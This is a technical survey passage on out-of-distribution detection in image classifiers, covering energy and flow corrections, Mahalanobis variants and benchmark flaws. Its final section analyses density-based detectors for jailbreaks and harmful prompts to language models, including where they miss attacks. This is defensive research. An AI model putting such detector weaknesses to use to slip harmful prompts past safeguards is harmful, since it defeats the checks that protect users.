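| CIFAR-100 | Far | 28.3% | 63.0% | 27.0% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | All six | 66.2% | 76.4% | 65.0% | 70.7% |

(The paper's summary prints 42.3% for nearest neighbours on near-OOD data with CIFAR-10, but its results for the two datasets average 45.3%.)

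With CIFAR-10 as ID, the corrected mixture falls between the mixture and the EBM in every group. On average, the EBM alone has a lower FPR95 than the corrected mixture but a slightly lower AUROC, 0.935 compared with 0.937. The EBM alone is the better choice when OOD inputs are expected to resemble CIFAR-10 photographs.

With CIFAR-100, removing the mixture raises FPR95 on far-OOD data from 27.0% to 63.0%. This fits the explanation that chains miss some clusters, since there are a hundred classes to cover instead of ten. On near-OOD data, however, the best detector in the table still accepts more than three-quarters of the OOD images, so improving the density estimate has helped little there.

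The two models also differ in more than the reference distribution. The standalone EBM uses 200 Langevin steps instead of 20, larger steps, a weaker penalty and a higher learning rate. Its chains start from samples of a standard 512-dimensional Gaussian, which typically have length 22.6, while every feature vector has length 1. Starting the chains nearer the features might improve the EBM's results on far-OOD data, so the gap on CIFAR-100 may be partly due to a poor choice of starting points.

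Comparing the two papers also gives a rough idea of how stable the results are. The mixture, which involves no random training once the features are fixed, has the same average AUROCs in both. The EBM's average with CIFAR-100 as ID is 0.795 in one paper and 0.789 in the other. For CIFAR-100 against Textures, the corrected mixture is 0.2 points worse than the plain mixture in the HEAT paper and 0.2 points better in the companion paper. These differences are similar in size to some of the gains from correction, though changes in the training settings may explain them.

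### Combining several corrected energies

The full HEAT detector corrects three existing detection scores and then combines them. One comes from a mixture fitted to the usual features, which are averages over positions in the image. Another comes from a mixture fitted to the standard deviations over those positions, which carry information about texture. The last is the logit energy. If E₁(x), …, E_K(x) are the corrected energies of an input, the combined energy is

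E_β(x) = (1/β) log Σₖ exp(βEₖ(x)).

If all K energies equal e, this formula gives e + (log K)/β instead of e. The extra term is the same for every input, so it shifts the threshold without affecting the ranking. With this term subtracted, energies of 2 and 6 give 4 when β is close to zero, 5.3 when β = 1 and almost 6 when β is large. A negative β gives more weight to the smaller energy, and β = −1 gives 2.7.

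With a large positive β, the combined score therefore rejects an input if any one detector assigns it high energy, and with a large negative β, it accepts an input if any one detector assigns it low energy. When β is near zero, the formula averages the energies. If all K densities are defined over the same features, this corresponds to multiplying the densities and taking the K-th root.

The choice of β also determines whether the unknown partition functions matter. Each energy omits its own log Z, so it contains an arbitrary constant. Adding 50 to one of two energies raises their average by 25 for every input, which doesn't change how the inputs are ranked. But if we take the larger energy instead of the average, it will be the one with the extra 50 for nearly every input. The energies therefore need comparable offsets when β is far from zero. Even an average needs comparable scales, since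 an energy multiplied by 100 would dominate it.

Averaging detectors' energies can improve detection even if no network corrects them. Suppose three detectors have independent normal errors, and OOD inputs raise each one's energy by one standard deviation on average. Each detector then has an AUROC of 0.76, but their average has an AUROC of 0.89. Real detectors built on one classifier would gain less because their errors are correlated.

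In the comparisons above, correcting one mixture raises average AUROC by 0.5 points with CIFAR-10 as ID and by 0.8 with CIFAR-100. Any further improvement in the full detector comes with composition. None of Lafon and colleagues' tables includes a combination of the same three detectors without correction, so the published results don't show how much of that further improvement uncorrected energies would have achieved.

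The ImageNet results also don't show whether the learned correction was necessary. The full detector has an average FPR95 of 34.4%, compared with 35.9% for DICE, which calculates the logit energy after removing the less important weights from the classifier's output layer. That lead of 1.5 points was enough to claim the best result at the time. HEAT's average AUROC is 0.926 in the text but 0.920 in the main table. The table's AUROCs for individual datasets average 0.9265, so 0.920 is probably a misprint.

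### Correcting a Gaussian with a flow

Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, had already corrected a Gaussian with a neural network, using a normalising flow instead of an energy. (Their method, ResFlow, is not the residual flow that Kim and Yoon used on images.)

It starts from a linear flow, z = Au + b, where u is standard Gaussian noise. The likelihood is highest when b is the mean of the features and AAᵀ is their covariance, so fitting a linear flow is the same as fitting a Gaussian. ResFlow keeps this linear map fixed and adds ten nonlinear blocks. Each block splits the vector u into two halves, leaves u₁ unchanged, and replaces u₂ with

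u₂ exp(s(u₁)) + t(u₁),

where s and t are small neural networks and the multiplication is separate for each coordinate. Their last layers start at zero, so every block initially leaves its input unchanged and the whole model starts as the Gaussian. Fixed rearrangements of the coordinates between blocks allow both halves to change.

We can write ResFlow in the same form as HEAT, with E(z) = log q(z) − log p(z) and Z = 1. Its density already integrates to one, so training needs neither a partition function nor Langevin samples. But each block must remain invertible, and ResFlow has no penalty like HEAT's to keep the model close to the Gaussian. For example, if s = −3 at some point, a coordinate 20 standard deviations from the mean moves to 1.0. Its contribution to the log-density, including the change in volume, rises from −200 to about −3.5. The flow could therefore classify an input as in-distribution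 even though its density under the Gaussian is extremely low.

Zisselman and Tamar stop training when the likelihood of held-out ID images no longer improves, which limits overfitting but doesn't test the density in regions without ID data. They train a separate flow for each class at each of several layers of the classifier. With CIFAR-100, they hold back 10,000 images, which leaves about 400 per class for training. With so few images, it is especially useful to start from a Gaussian whose covariance is estimated from all the classes.

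Starting from the Gaussian made training more reliable. Zisselman and Tamar measured the AUROC against Tiny ImageNet as each flow trained, using only the first layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. ResFlow started at the Gaussian's 0.970 and improved steadily to 0.984, while an ordinary flow started low and rose erratically to 0.970. But the first layer mostly responds to edges and fine patterns, so these high values suggest the image sets differed in low-level detail. In the companion paper's tests, which used the last layer, no detector had an AUROC above 0.811 on the same two datasets.

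The next table shows AUROCs with several layers combined. The Mahalanobis column includes Lee and colleagues' small change to the input. Zisselman and Tamar tuned the layer weights and the size of the input change on adversarial images, without using any OOD images.

| Network and datasets | Mahalanobis | ResFlow, input unchanged | ResFlow, input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 0.662 | 0.820 | 0.872 |
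| ResNet, CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet | 0.769 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.932 | 0.907 | 0.951 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.976 | 0.983 | 0.973 |

ResFlow improves greatly on the Gaussian for the first two pairs, but neither version beats the Gaussian on every pair. Without the input change, ResFlow does worse than the Gaussian on CIFAR-100 against SVHN with the ResNet. With the change, it does worse on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with the DenseNet, another image classifier. A user would have to choose between the versions without knowing which OOD data to expect.

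The largest gains also depend on how Zisselman and Tamar tuned the detectors. When they tuned on adversarial images, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for CIFAR-100 against LSUN was 0.662. When they tuned on images from the OOD dataset, it rose to 0.982, and ResFlow reached 0.991. Much of the Gaussian's poor result therefore came from the settings chosen on adversarial images.

Lafon and colleagues report that HEAT outperforms ResFlow, but they don't include ResFlow in their tables. The published figures aren't directly comparable, because ResFlow combines several layers and may change the input, whereas the simple corrected mixture uses one layer and leaves the input alone. Ren and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about the last layer, where replacing Gaussians with small flows raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 by 1.2 points, a gain similar to that from the learned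 energy. The much larger improvements in the ResFlow paper may therefore come partly from earlier layers, where features are less likely to be Gaussian.

### Related detectors since HEAT

Recent detectors use only parts of this idea. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding unfamiliar objects in road scenes. A frozen network labels each pixel, and a flow with a Gaussian base estimates the evidence that the pixel is ID and the evidence that it is OOD. These two amounts become the parameters of a Beta distribution, a distribution over probabilities, whose spread indicates how uncertain the detector is. Unlike HEAT, the method trains on outliers, made by pasting objects from other photographs into street scenes.

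Kim and colleagues added their uncertainty measure to RPL, an existing detector that attaches an extra branch to the frozen network. FPR95 fell from 4.8% to 3.5% on a test set of small road obstacles, but rose from 0.85% to 1.03% on a second set with artificially inserted objects. On a third, RoadAnomaly, they compared against a stronger version of RPL. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 71.6% to 75.5%, but FPR95 also rose, from 17.7% to 18.5%.

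One of the losses in Kim and colleagues' paper is max(−m·Var, 0), where m is 0 or 1 and Var is the variance of the Beta distribution. A variance can't be negative, so this loss is always zero and has no effect on training. The code may use a different formula, but the printed one doesn't explain the gains.

Other recent EBMs don't use a Gaussian. Lee and colleagues sometimes replace the class label with a blank one when they train their transformer, so at test time it can score an unlabeled image in a single pass. Zemouri's autoencoder guides the sampling but, unlike a mixture, doesn't control the energy far from the data. Zemouri's detection results, for a model trained on MNIST digits, are the best values reached during training, so they are probably optimistic.

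Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of HEAT, although its code is public. Repeated training runs would show whether gains of less than one AUROC point are reliable. It would also help to start the EBM's chains closer to the features and to combine the three detectors without their corrections.

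## What the features allow and how density scores compare

HEAT's learned correction raised the mixture's average AUROC by less than one point. A better density estimate can't help much if ID and OOD images have the same features, or if most feature directions are unrelated to the difference between them. Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of a detector's error comes from each cause.

### Splitting the error

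They took the features of four classifiers trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers, and tested them on Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. The last is a near-OOD set from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, and contains only classes that don't overlap with ImageNet's 1,000. For each combination they calculated three AUROCs:

1. The Mahalanobis distance on all the features.
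2. The Mahalanobis distance after PCA on the ID and OOD features together, keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gives the highest AUROC.
3. A linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD features, tested on features held back from its training. Li and colleagues call it an oracle, because a real detector has no OOD data to learn from.

Suppose the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75, which rises to 0.87 after choosing components, and the linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.92. The Mahalanobis distance then has an error (1 − AUROC) of 0.25. Li and colleagues would attribute 0.08 of this to indistinguishable features, since even the linear classifier makes that error, and 0.12 to irrelevant features, since choosing components removes it. The remaining 0.05 has other causes, which could include a poor Gaussian fit.

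In the experiments, choosing the components raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier. The relative Mahalanobis distance is also meant to reduce the effect of irrelevant directions, but it uses only ID data. On ImageNet-OOD, it hardly improved on the plain distance for the transformers and sometimes did worse.

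### Is a linear classifier really a bound?

A feature-based detector can have a lower error than the linear classifier, although Li and colleagues treat the classifier's error as a minimum for any such detector. Suppose the ID features follow 0.5 N(−3, 1) + 0.5 N(3, 1) and the OOD features follow N(0, 1). A linear rule can only rank inputs from left to right or from right to left, and by symmetry both rankings have an AUROC of 0.5. Scoring inputs by the true ID density gives an AUROC of about 0.93 and uses no OOD data.

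The highest AUROC the features allow is that of the ratio of OOD density to ID density. A linear classifier can reach it when the logarithm of that ratio is a linear function of the features, as it is for two Gaussians with the same covariance. Otherwise, the classifier overestimates the unavoidable error, and too little training data makes the overestimate worse. With hundreds or thousands of features, a linear classifier can separate the data along many directions, so the estimate may still be close. Training a nonlinear classifier on the same features would be a useful check.

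The share attributed to irrelevant features isn't exact either. PCA always keeps the directions with the largest variance, and there were only four sizes to choose from, so a better choice of directions might remove more of the error.

### When the features leave out the difference

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of in-distribution images correctly, but Mahalanobis distance on its features detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network could reach that accuracy without any feature that separates dogs from cats, and the two animals overlap almost entirely in a plot of the first two principal components. The plot doesn't show whether a classifier trained on these features with examples of dogs could separate the two using the other components.

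*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar dependence on what a network has learned. A kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian on every training feature, detected ink-marked images with an AUROC of 0.807 when the marks looked like the region the classifier relies on, and 0.557 when they didn't. The difference was much smaller for colour charts, 0.601 against 0.584. An obvious foreign object can therefore be hard to detect if it doesn't look like what the classifier relies on.

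Larger networks learn more varied features but don't remove the problem. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks, from a ResNet-18 to a very large DINOv2 vision transformer. On ImageNet-OOD, the linear classifier's error fell slowly with network size and was still above 5% for the largest network. Even with that network, the best of six detectors performed much worse than the linear classifier. Using OOD data to choose components removed much of the difference.

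Scale helped considerably. At the 95% threshold, the ResNet-18 accepted between 83% and 86% of ImageNet-OOD images, depending on which of four logit-based scores the detector used. The largest DINOv2 network accepted between 45% and 56%.

### Choosing directions without OOD data

The useful directions can differ between OOD datasets, so directions chosen for one may not work for another. Li and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer by taking the 32 leading components of its ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD features. Using these components improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse.

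Filtering features using ID data alone can still reduce the harm from irrelevant directions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, fitted PCA only to ID features and kept enough components to preserve a fixed share of the variance. For convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 comparisons and worsened it in 14. However, the filtered distance was not in the best group of detectors in any of their settings.

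### A worse mixture that detects better

Li and colleagues also tested whether a mixture that fits the ID features better detects OOD inputs better. They fitted the usual class-conditional mixture with a tied covariance Σ to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50. Then they moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix,

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + αI,

with α going from 0 to 1. The likelihood of ID test images fell as the covariance moved away from the fitted one, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

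With α = 1, the detector measures the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, so directions with large variance count most. This can help, for example, when the ID features have variance 4 in one direction and 0.01 in each of 100 others, and the OOD features have the same variances but a mean 6 units away in the first direction.

| Covariance in the model | Average log-likelihood of ID inputs | AUROC |
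|---|---|---|
| True covariance | Highest possible | 0.67 |
| Identity | 182 nats lower | 0.97 |

Nearly all of the 182 nats come from the 100 directions in which ID and OOD features look the same. Modeling the variances in those directions correctly improves the fit, but it also gives random variation there more weight in the distance. If the OOD mean is instead 0.3 away in one of those narrow directions, which is also three standard deviations, using the true covariance again gives an AUROC of 0.67, while using the identity gives only 0.52.

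Selecting a detector by ID likelihood can therefore lead to the worse choice, because likelihood improves with accuracy in every direction, whether or not OOD inputs differ there. Similarly, a misplaced mean improved detection in Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example. Among normalising flows trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, the models with the lowest ID likelihood detected OOD inputs badly, but beyond some point the AUROC fell as the likelihood kept improving.

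The experiment covers only one network and one OOD dataset, so it doesn't show that the identity is a good default. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) cites the experiment in support of its analysis of whitening, which rescales every direction to equal variance. But Sehwag and colleagues found that the highest-variance directions of their contrastive CIFAR-10 features were the least useful, so moving towards the identity would probably hurt detection on such features.

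### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD, by Zhang and colleagues, is the usual benchmark for comparing detectors. The table gives its AUROCs for two scores computed from logits. Temperature-scaled softmax divides the logits by a constant before computing the maximum probability. The networks are ResNet-18s, except for a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet.

| ID dataset | Softmax, near-OOD | Softmax, far-OOD | Logit energy, near-OOD | Logit energy, far-OOD |
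|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.809 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.837 | 0.908 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet | 0.771 | 0.876 | 0.759 | 0.895 |

The energy is slightly better on far-OOD data and equal or slightly worse on near-OOD data. The Mahalanobis distance does far worse than either on ImageNet-200. *BootOOD* (2025) lists its AUROC as 0.619 on near-OOD and 0.747 on far-OOD data, and its FPR95 as 79% and 62%. Järve and colleagues fitted a single diagonal Gaussian on this dataset, without using classes or correlations, and it reached AUROCs of 0.709 and 0.772. Details of the features may explain part of that difference, but the difference is consistent with the covariance experiment, in which the more accurate mixture was the worse detector.

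### Large networks reverse the order

These networks are small by current standards, and none of them had extra pretraining data. Müller and Hein tested much stronger ones, including three that trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet. The table gives their FPR95 with ImageNet as ID, averaged over NINCO and SSB-hard (another set of classes close to ImageNet's) for near-OOD, and over Textures, OpenImage-O and iNaturalist for far-OOD:

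| Detection score | ConvNeXtV2-B: near | ConvNeXtV2-B: far | SwinV2-B: near | SwinV2-B: far | DeiT3-B/16: near | DeiT3-B/16: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51% | 27% | 56% | 35% | 67% | 48% |
| Logit energy | 39% | 19% | 43% | 30% | 61% | 51% |
| Nearest neighbours | 50% | 19% | 70% | 20% | 63% | 25% |
| Mahalanobis | 42% | 14% | 70% | 23% | 63% | 25% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 35% | 12% | 47% | 13% | 51% | 20% |

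On far-OOD data, the plain Mahalanobis distance beats the logit energy on all three networks, and normalising the features, as Mahalanobis++ does, improves it further. On near-OOD data, the energy beats the plain distance on all three, but Mahalanobis++ beats the energy on all but SwinV2-B. Across all 44 models tested and both kinds of OOD data, the average FPR95 was 52.7% for the softmax probability, 53.0% for the energy and 34.9% for Mahalanobis++.

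The training method can matter more than the architecture. On one ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy, the logit energy had an FPR95 of 95.9%, no better than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 49.5%. On another ResNet-50, trained by supervised contrastive learning, the energy had an FPR95 of 47.3% and the Mahalanobis distance 95.5%. Mahalanobis++ avoided both failures, with 52.0% on the first and 44.5% on the second.

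*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, no detector was best for every recipe. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the original ResNet-50 recipe, but fell slightly for recipes that gained further accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending training images.

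Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection scores and looked for groups of top scores with no statistically significant differences in performance. They sorted OOD datasets into near, mid and far by distance in CLIP's feature space. On convolutional networks trained from scratch, the logit energy and the maximum logit were most consistently among the top scores for near-OOD data. Scores based on class prototypes, decision boundaries and neighbours did better on far-OOD data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the top scores were mostly based on the error in reconstructing the features from a few principal directions.

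On the smaller datasets, Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and in 61% on the transformers, but it was rarely among the top group of detectors. On ImageNet, it was the best detector in 34% of comparisons, more than any other, while the plain distance was best in 6%. Density scores of this kind therefore seem to suit large networks trained on many classes better than small networks trained from scratch.

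Since logits and distances fail in different cases, some detectors combine them. *CORE* (2026) adds the classifier's confidence to a score from the part of the features that doesn't affect the logits. Its average AUROC over five combinations of network and dataset was 0.849, the highest of the methods it compared, and it came first in three of the five. Li and colleagues tried a simpler sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores, which helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

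### Errors in the test sets

Some of the apparent errors are correct decisions. Müller and Hein note that most OpenOOD test sets for ImageNet contain ID images, and a detector that correctly accepts one of these is counted as wrong. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that cleaning 11 OOD datasets lowered FPR95 on all of them and reduced the average from 22.6% to 12.2%. The reductions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for a set of plants to 25.1 for Species.

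A modest amount of contamination is enough to cause this. If a share c of the OOD set is really ID, and the detector accepts 95% of those images, then

measured FPR95 = 0.95c + (1 − c)f,

where f is the share of true OOD images it accepts. With f = 12.2%, contamination of about 13% produces the measured 22.6%. Even a perfect detector would appear to have an FPR95 of about 12%.

If every detector accepts the same share of the hidden ID images, contamination narrows the gaps between detectors but leaves their order unchanged. However, these images may be unusual examples of their classes, which would give an advantage to detectors that wrongly reject unusual ID images. With SwinV2-B, the order depends on the dataset. The logit energy beats Mahalanobis++ on SSB-hard (47.8% against 62.0%, where lower is better) but loses to it on NINCO (38.3% against 31.3%), which its creators checked for ID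 images. The two datasets also contain different classes, so contamination may not explain the reversal.

A mistake in the protocol can distort results more than a few stray images can. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a benchmark whose OOD set included a class the model had trained on. The AUROC was 0.326, which looks like a serious detector failure, but it rose to 0.911 once the protocol was corrected.

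Near-OOD detection is hard even with clean data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* draws an OOD set from ImageNet's validation set. Every combination of its 21 detectors and eight supervised models has an FPR95 of at least 64.4%. For every model, a detector from the Mahalanobis family is the best or within 2.3 points of the best.

### Thresholds and tuning

Rankings also depend on which threshold a metric uses. Suppose two detectors both give ID inputs suspicion scores from N(0, 1). The first gives OOD inputs scores from N(2, 1), and the second gives them scores from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The first has the higher AUROC (0.921 against 0.910), but the second has the lower FPR95 (25% against 36%). Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier mainly used a measure that averages over thresholds. When they switched to FPR95, the original winner stayed in the best group in 83% of 48 settings,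 but the groups grew from an average of 2.5 detectors to 4.1, so FPR95 separated the detectors less clearly.

The 95% threshold depends on the most suspicious ID images, which aren't necessarily detector errors. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and a classifier is rightly uncertain about their labels. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Excluding ambiguous or misclassified ID images from a benchmark will make such scores look better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, so their results aren't directly comparable with OpenOOD's.

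Tuning also gives detectors an advantage that may not carry over to deployment. The early Mahalanobis results came from settings chosen with OOD images from the test dataset. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used only ID data, but they tuned for their averaged measure, and tuning for FPR95 might have changed which detectors did best.

They also tried to predict which detectors would work well without using OOD data, based on eight measurements of how tightly the training features cluster by class and how well the clusters line up with the classifier's weights. A predictor trained on VGG-13 networks chose a shortlist for each ResNet-18. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. Part of this improvement comes from shortlisting about eight detectors instead of choosing one, although random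 shortlists of the same size did worse. On 47 ImageNet networks, random shortlists did about as well as the predictor's.

### Better features or a few examples

Pretraining on more classes can supply features that a narrow classifier lacks. In Müller and Hein's tests, pretraining a ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-21K reduced the FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ from 44.6% to 24.3% and that of the logit energy from 90.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy rose only from 84.4% to 86.3%.

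Part of such a gain may arise because pretraining included the OOD classes. ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21K images, and Li and colleagues found that AUROC on it jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while accuracy barely changed. Having seen more classes helps a deployed system, but it means the benchmark doesn't measure how well the detector handles classes that are new to the network.

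Normalising the features adds no information, so it can't help detect dogs whose features match those of cats. Its large gains show that some of the Mahalanobis distance's error came from a bad fit, which is easier to repair than missing information. Mahalanobis++ on a pretrained ConvNeXtV2-L gave the best NINCO result among Müller and Hein's 44 networks, an FPR95 of 18.4%.

A few OOD examples can help identify the useful directions, as Sehwag and colleagues found with five images per OOD class. The benefit depends on how closely the examples resemble later inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third "OOD" class. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

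Training on a broad collection of outliers covers more cases but can make the classifier less accurate. When Li and colleagues applied Outlier Exposure to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved detection on most OOD datasets but not on MNIST. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on ID classes under changed conditions, such as noise, blur or a different source of photographs. That loss may be unacceptable if the classifier has to work with a new camera.

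*Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of ID examples instead. Its detector runs an image through a diffusion model trained on one dataset and measures the total size of the model's noise predictions and how much they change between noise levels. It then compares both measurements with those of about 100 ID images from the new task. Its AUROC averaged 0.937 over 12 pairs of datasets, compared with 0.580 for a plain likelihood and 0.479 for Du and Mordatch's EBM.

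These averages are weaker evidence against density models than they appear, because the baselines were trained only on CIFAR-10, even where SVHN or CelebA was the ID dataset. The likelihood has an AUROC of 0.046 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.954 with the roles reversed. The two values sum to one because the same score ranks the same images, so averaging over both directions pulls any such baseline towards 0.5. On the four pairs with CIFAR-10 as ID, the new detector averages 0.837, the likelihood 0.435 and the EBM 0.518. The new detector's advantage is still large, but on CIFAR-100, the only near-OOD set of the four, its AUROC is 0.547, slightly below the likelihood's 0.555.

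## Gaussian density detectors on language and robot models

The diffusion-based detector of Li, Qin and colleagues needed about 100 images to establish what was normal for a new task. Detectors for language and robot models depend even more on such a reference set. Prompts come without class labels, so labels can't define a mixture's components. A language model's training data are very broad and often unpublished, and may include the kind of text a detector should flag. Researchers therefore collect acceptable inputs and treat anything unlike them as OOD.

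Density relative to a reference set measures how unusual an input is, not how harmful it is. A question about medieval bookbinding is unusual but harmless, while a request for help with a theft can use ordinary words. A test needs to include unusual but harmless inputs to show whether a detector responds to harm or only to unfamiliarity.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested a Mahalanobis distance fitted to 414 harmless prompts from one dataset. The detector caught jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, almost perfectly when the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset. Its performance fell significantly when the test included harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind.

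Some detectors also use harmful examples. *TrajGuard* (2026) fits one Gaussian to a model's internal activations on harmless text and another to its activations on harmful text. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) computes a safe mean and an unsafe mean with a shared covariance, and flags inputs far from both as OOD, without determining whether they are harmful. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) needs only harmless examples. It tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours in a fixed reference set change from layer to layer, and had the best AUROC in 31 of 40 model-attack combinations.

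### Scoring a prompt by its neighbours

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, also use only safe text. Their method, T3, has four steps:

1. Convert m reference prompts and n test prompts into vectors of length 1, using three different text encoders.
2. Around each reference prompt, draw a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts. Around each test prompt, draw a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the test prompts.
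3. For each test prompt and encoder, compute the four statistics in the table below.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts, with between 1 and 64 components chosen by BIC, and flag any prompt with low likelihood.

| Statistic | Value for a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if it lies in any reference prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The number of reference balls that contain it, divided by km |
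| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside its own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if its own ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 |

A second version of T3 replaces the mixture with a one-class support vector machine. Both density models describe a prompt's position relative to its neighbours, not its text or embedding directly.

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the test batch. Suppose k = 5 and there are as many test prompts as reference prompts, all of them safe. A prompt has coverage 0 only if its five nearest neighbours in the combined set are all test prompts, which happens with a probability of about 1/32. If the batch instead contains many similar harmful prompts, they are one another's nearest neighbours, so most of them have coverage 0. The paper's limiting formula gives 0.7% rather than 1/32 for the safe batch because it treats every ball as holding the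 same probability, but this doesn't affect its conclusion that coverage falls when the two distributions differ.

If only one prompt in a batch is harmful, however, neither coverage nor recall can reveal it. Its ball must extend to the safe test prompts, which follow the same distribution as the reference prompts. Its chance of coverage 0 is therefore still about 1/32, and its recall follows the same distribution as a safe prompt's.

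This matters because the detector's low error rates come mostly from recall and coverage. On four benchmarks, FPR95 was between 21% and 35% with only precision and density, between 0.1% and 4% with only recall and coverage, and at most 1.6% with all four measures. Ganguly and colleagues did not vary the share of harmful prompts in the batch, so the low error rates may not hold for a service where harmful prompts are rare.

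### Error rates on harmful prompts

The main tests use 40,000 safe prompts from collections of instructions for AI assistants, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Ganguly and colleagues describe FPR95 as the share of safe prompts the detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. However, their reported values appear to use Liang and colleagues' definition, the share of harmful prompts the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of safe ones, because they match whole numbers of harmful prompts. For example, one test has 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, and its FPR95 of 4.35% equals 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but does not match any whole number of the 250 safe ones.

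The next table gives these miss rates for T3 with its mixture and for three baselines. One baseline is a plain mixture that has eight components with a tied covariance and uses the embeddings directly. The other two are PolyGuard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, and Perspective, a commercial service for scoring toxicity.

| Harmful dataset | T3 | Plain mixture | PolyGuard | Perspective |
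|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.5% | 96.4% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.7% | 97.6% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 20.8% | 97.6% | 54.5% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 15.8% | 99.8% | 66.5% | 95.6% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 67.0% | 99.0% | 64.5% | 95.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 78.5% | 99.7% | 72.7% | 84.3% |

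T3 does very well on offensive posts and hate speech but misses most of HarmBench and BeaverTails. The paper claims a 37-fold improvement on OffensEval, but it is comparing T3's one-class version with a classifier that misses 75.2%, and PolyGuard and Perspective both do better than that classifier. The improvement over Perspective is about 26-fold on OffensEval and threefold on Davidson, and Perspective beats both versions of T3 on Civil Comments.

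The choice of encoder also matters. With a 4-billion-parameter embedding model, the T3 mixture's miss rate on OffensEval rose from 2.5% to 31.4%.

The plain mixture's AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful instructions. It usually assigned higher density to harmful instructions than to safe prompts, much as flows trained on photographs assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers. This is probably because the harmful requests are short, clear instructions, while the safe prompts are more varied.

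### Did the tests measure harm?

In most of these tests, the safe prompts are requests to an assistant, while many of the toxic texts are social-media posts. A detector could separate the two by style alone, and the tests include no harmless social-media posts to check for this. The same problem affects the multilingual tests, where T3's one-class version had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful text has the same geometric signature in every language. The test would need harmless prompts from similar sources in each language to rule out other differences between the datasets.

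On WildGuardMix, a prompt counts as harmful if human or AI annotators labelled it harmful or if it is adversarial, meaning its wording imitates an attack. T3 is therefore counted as correct when it flags a harmless prompt with adversarial wording. With these labels, the mixture's miss rate was 38.1% on the human-annotated part.

OR-Bench comes closer to distinguishing harmful prompts from unusual ones, because its safe prompts resemble requests that a model should refuse. The T3 mixture missed 133 of OR-Bench's 600 toxic prompts, or 22.2%, while the safety classifier Llama Guard missed 14.8%. But Ganguly and colleagues fitted this mixture to 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, so the result doesn't show how often a detector fitted to general prompts would reject safe prompts like these.

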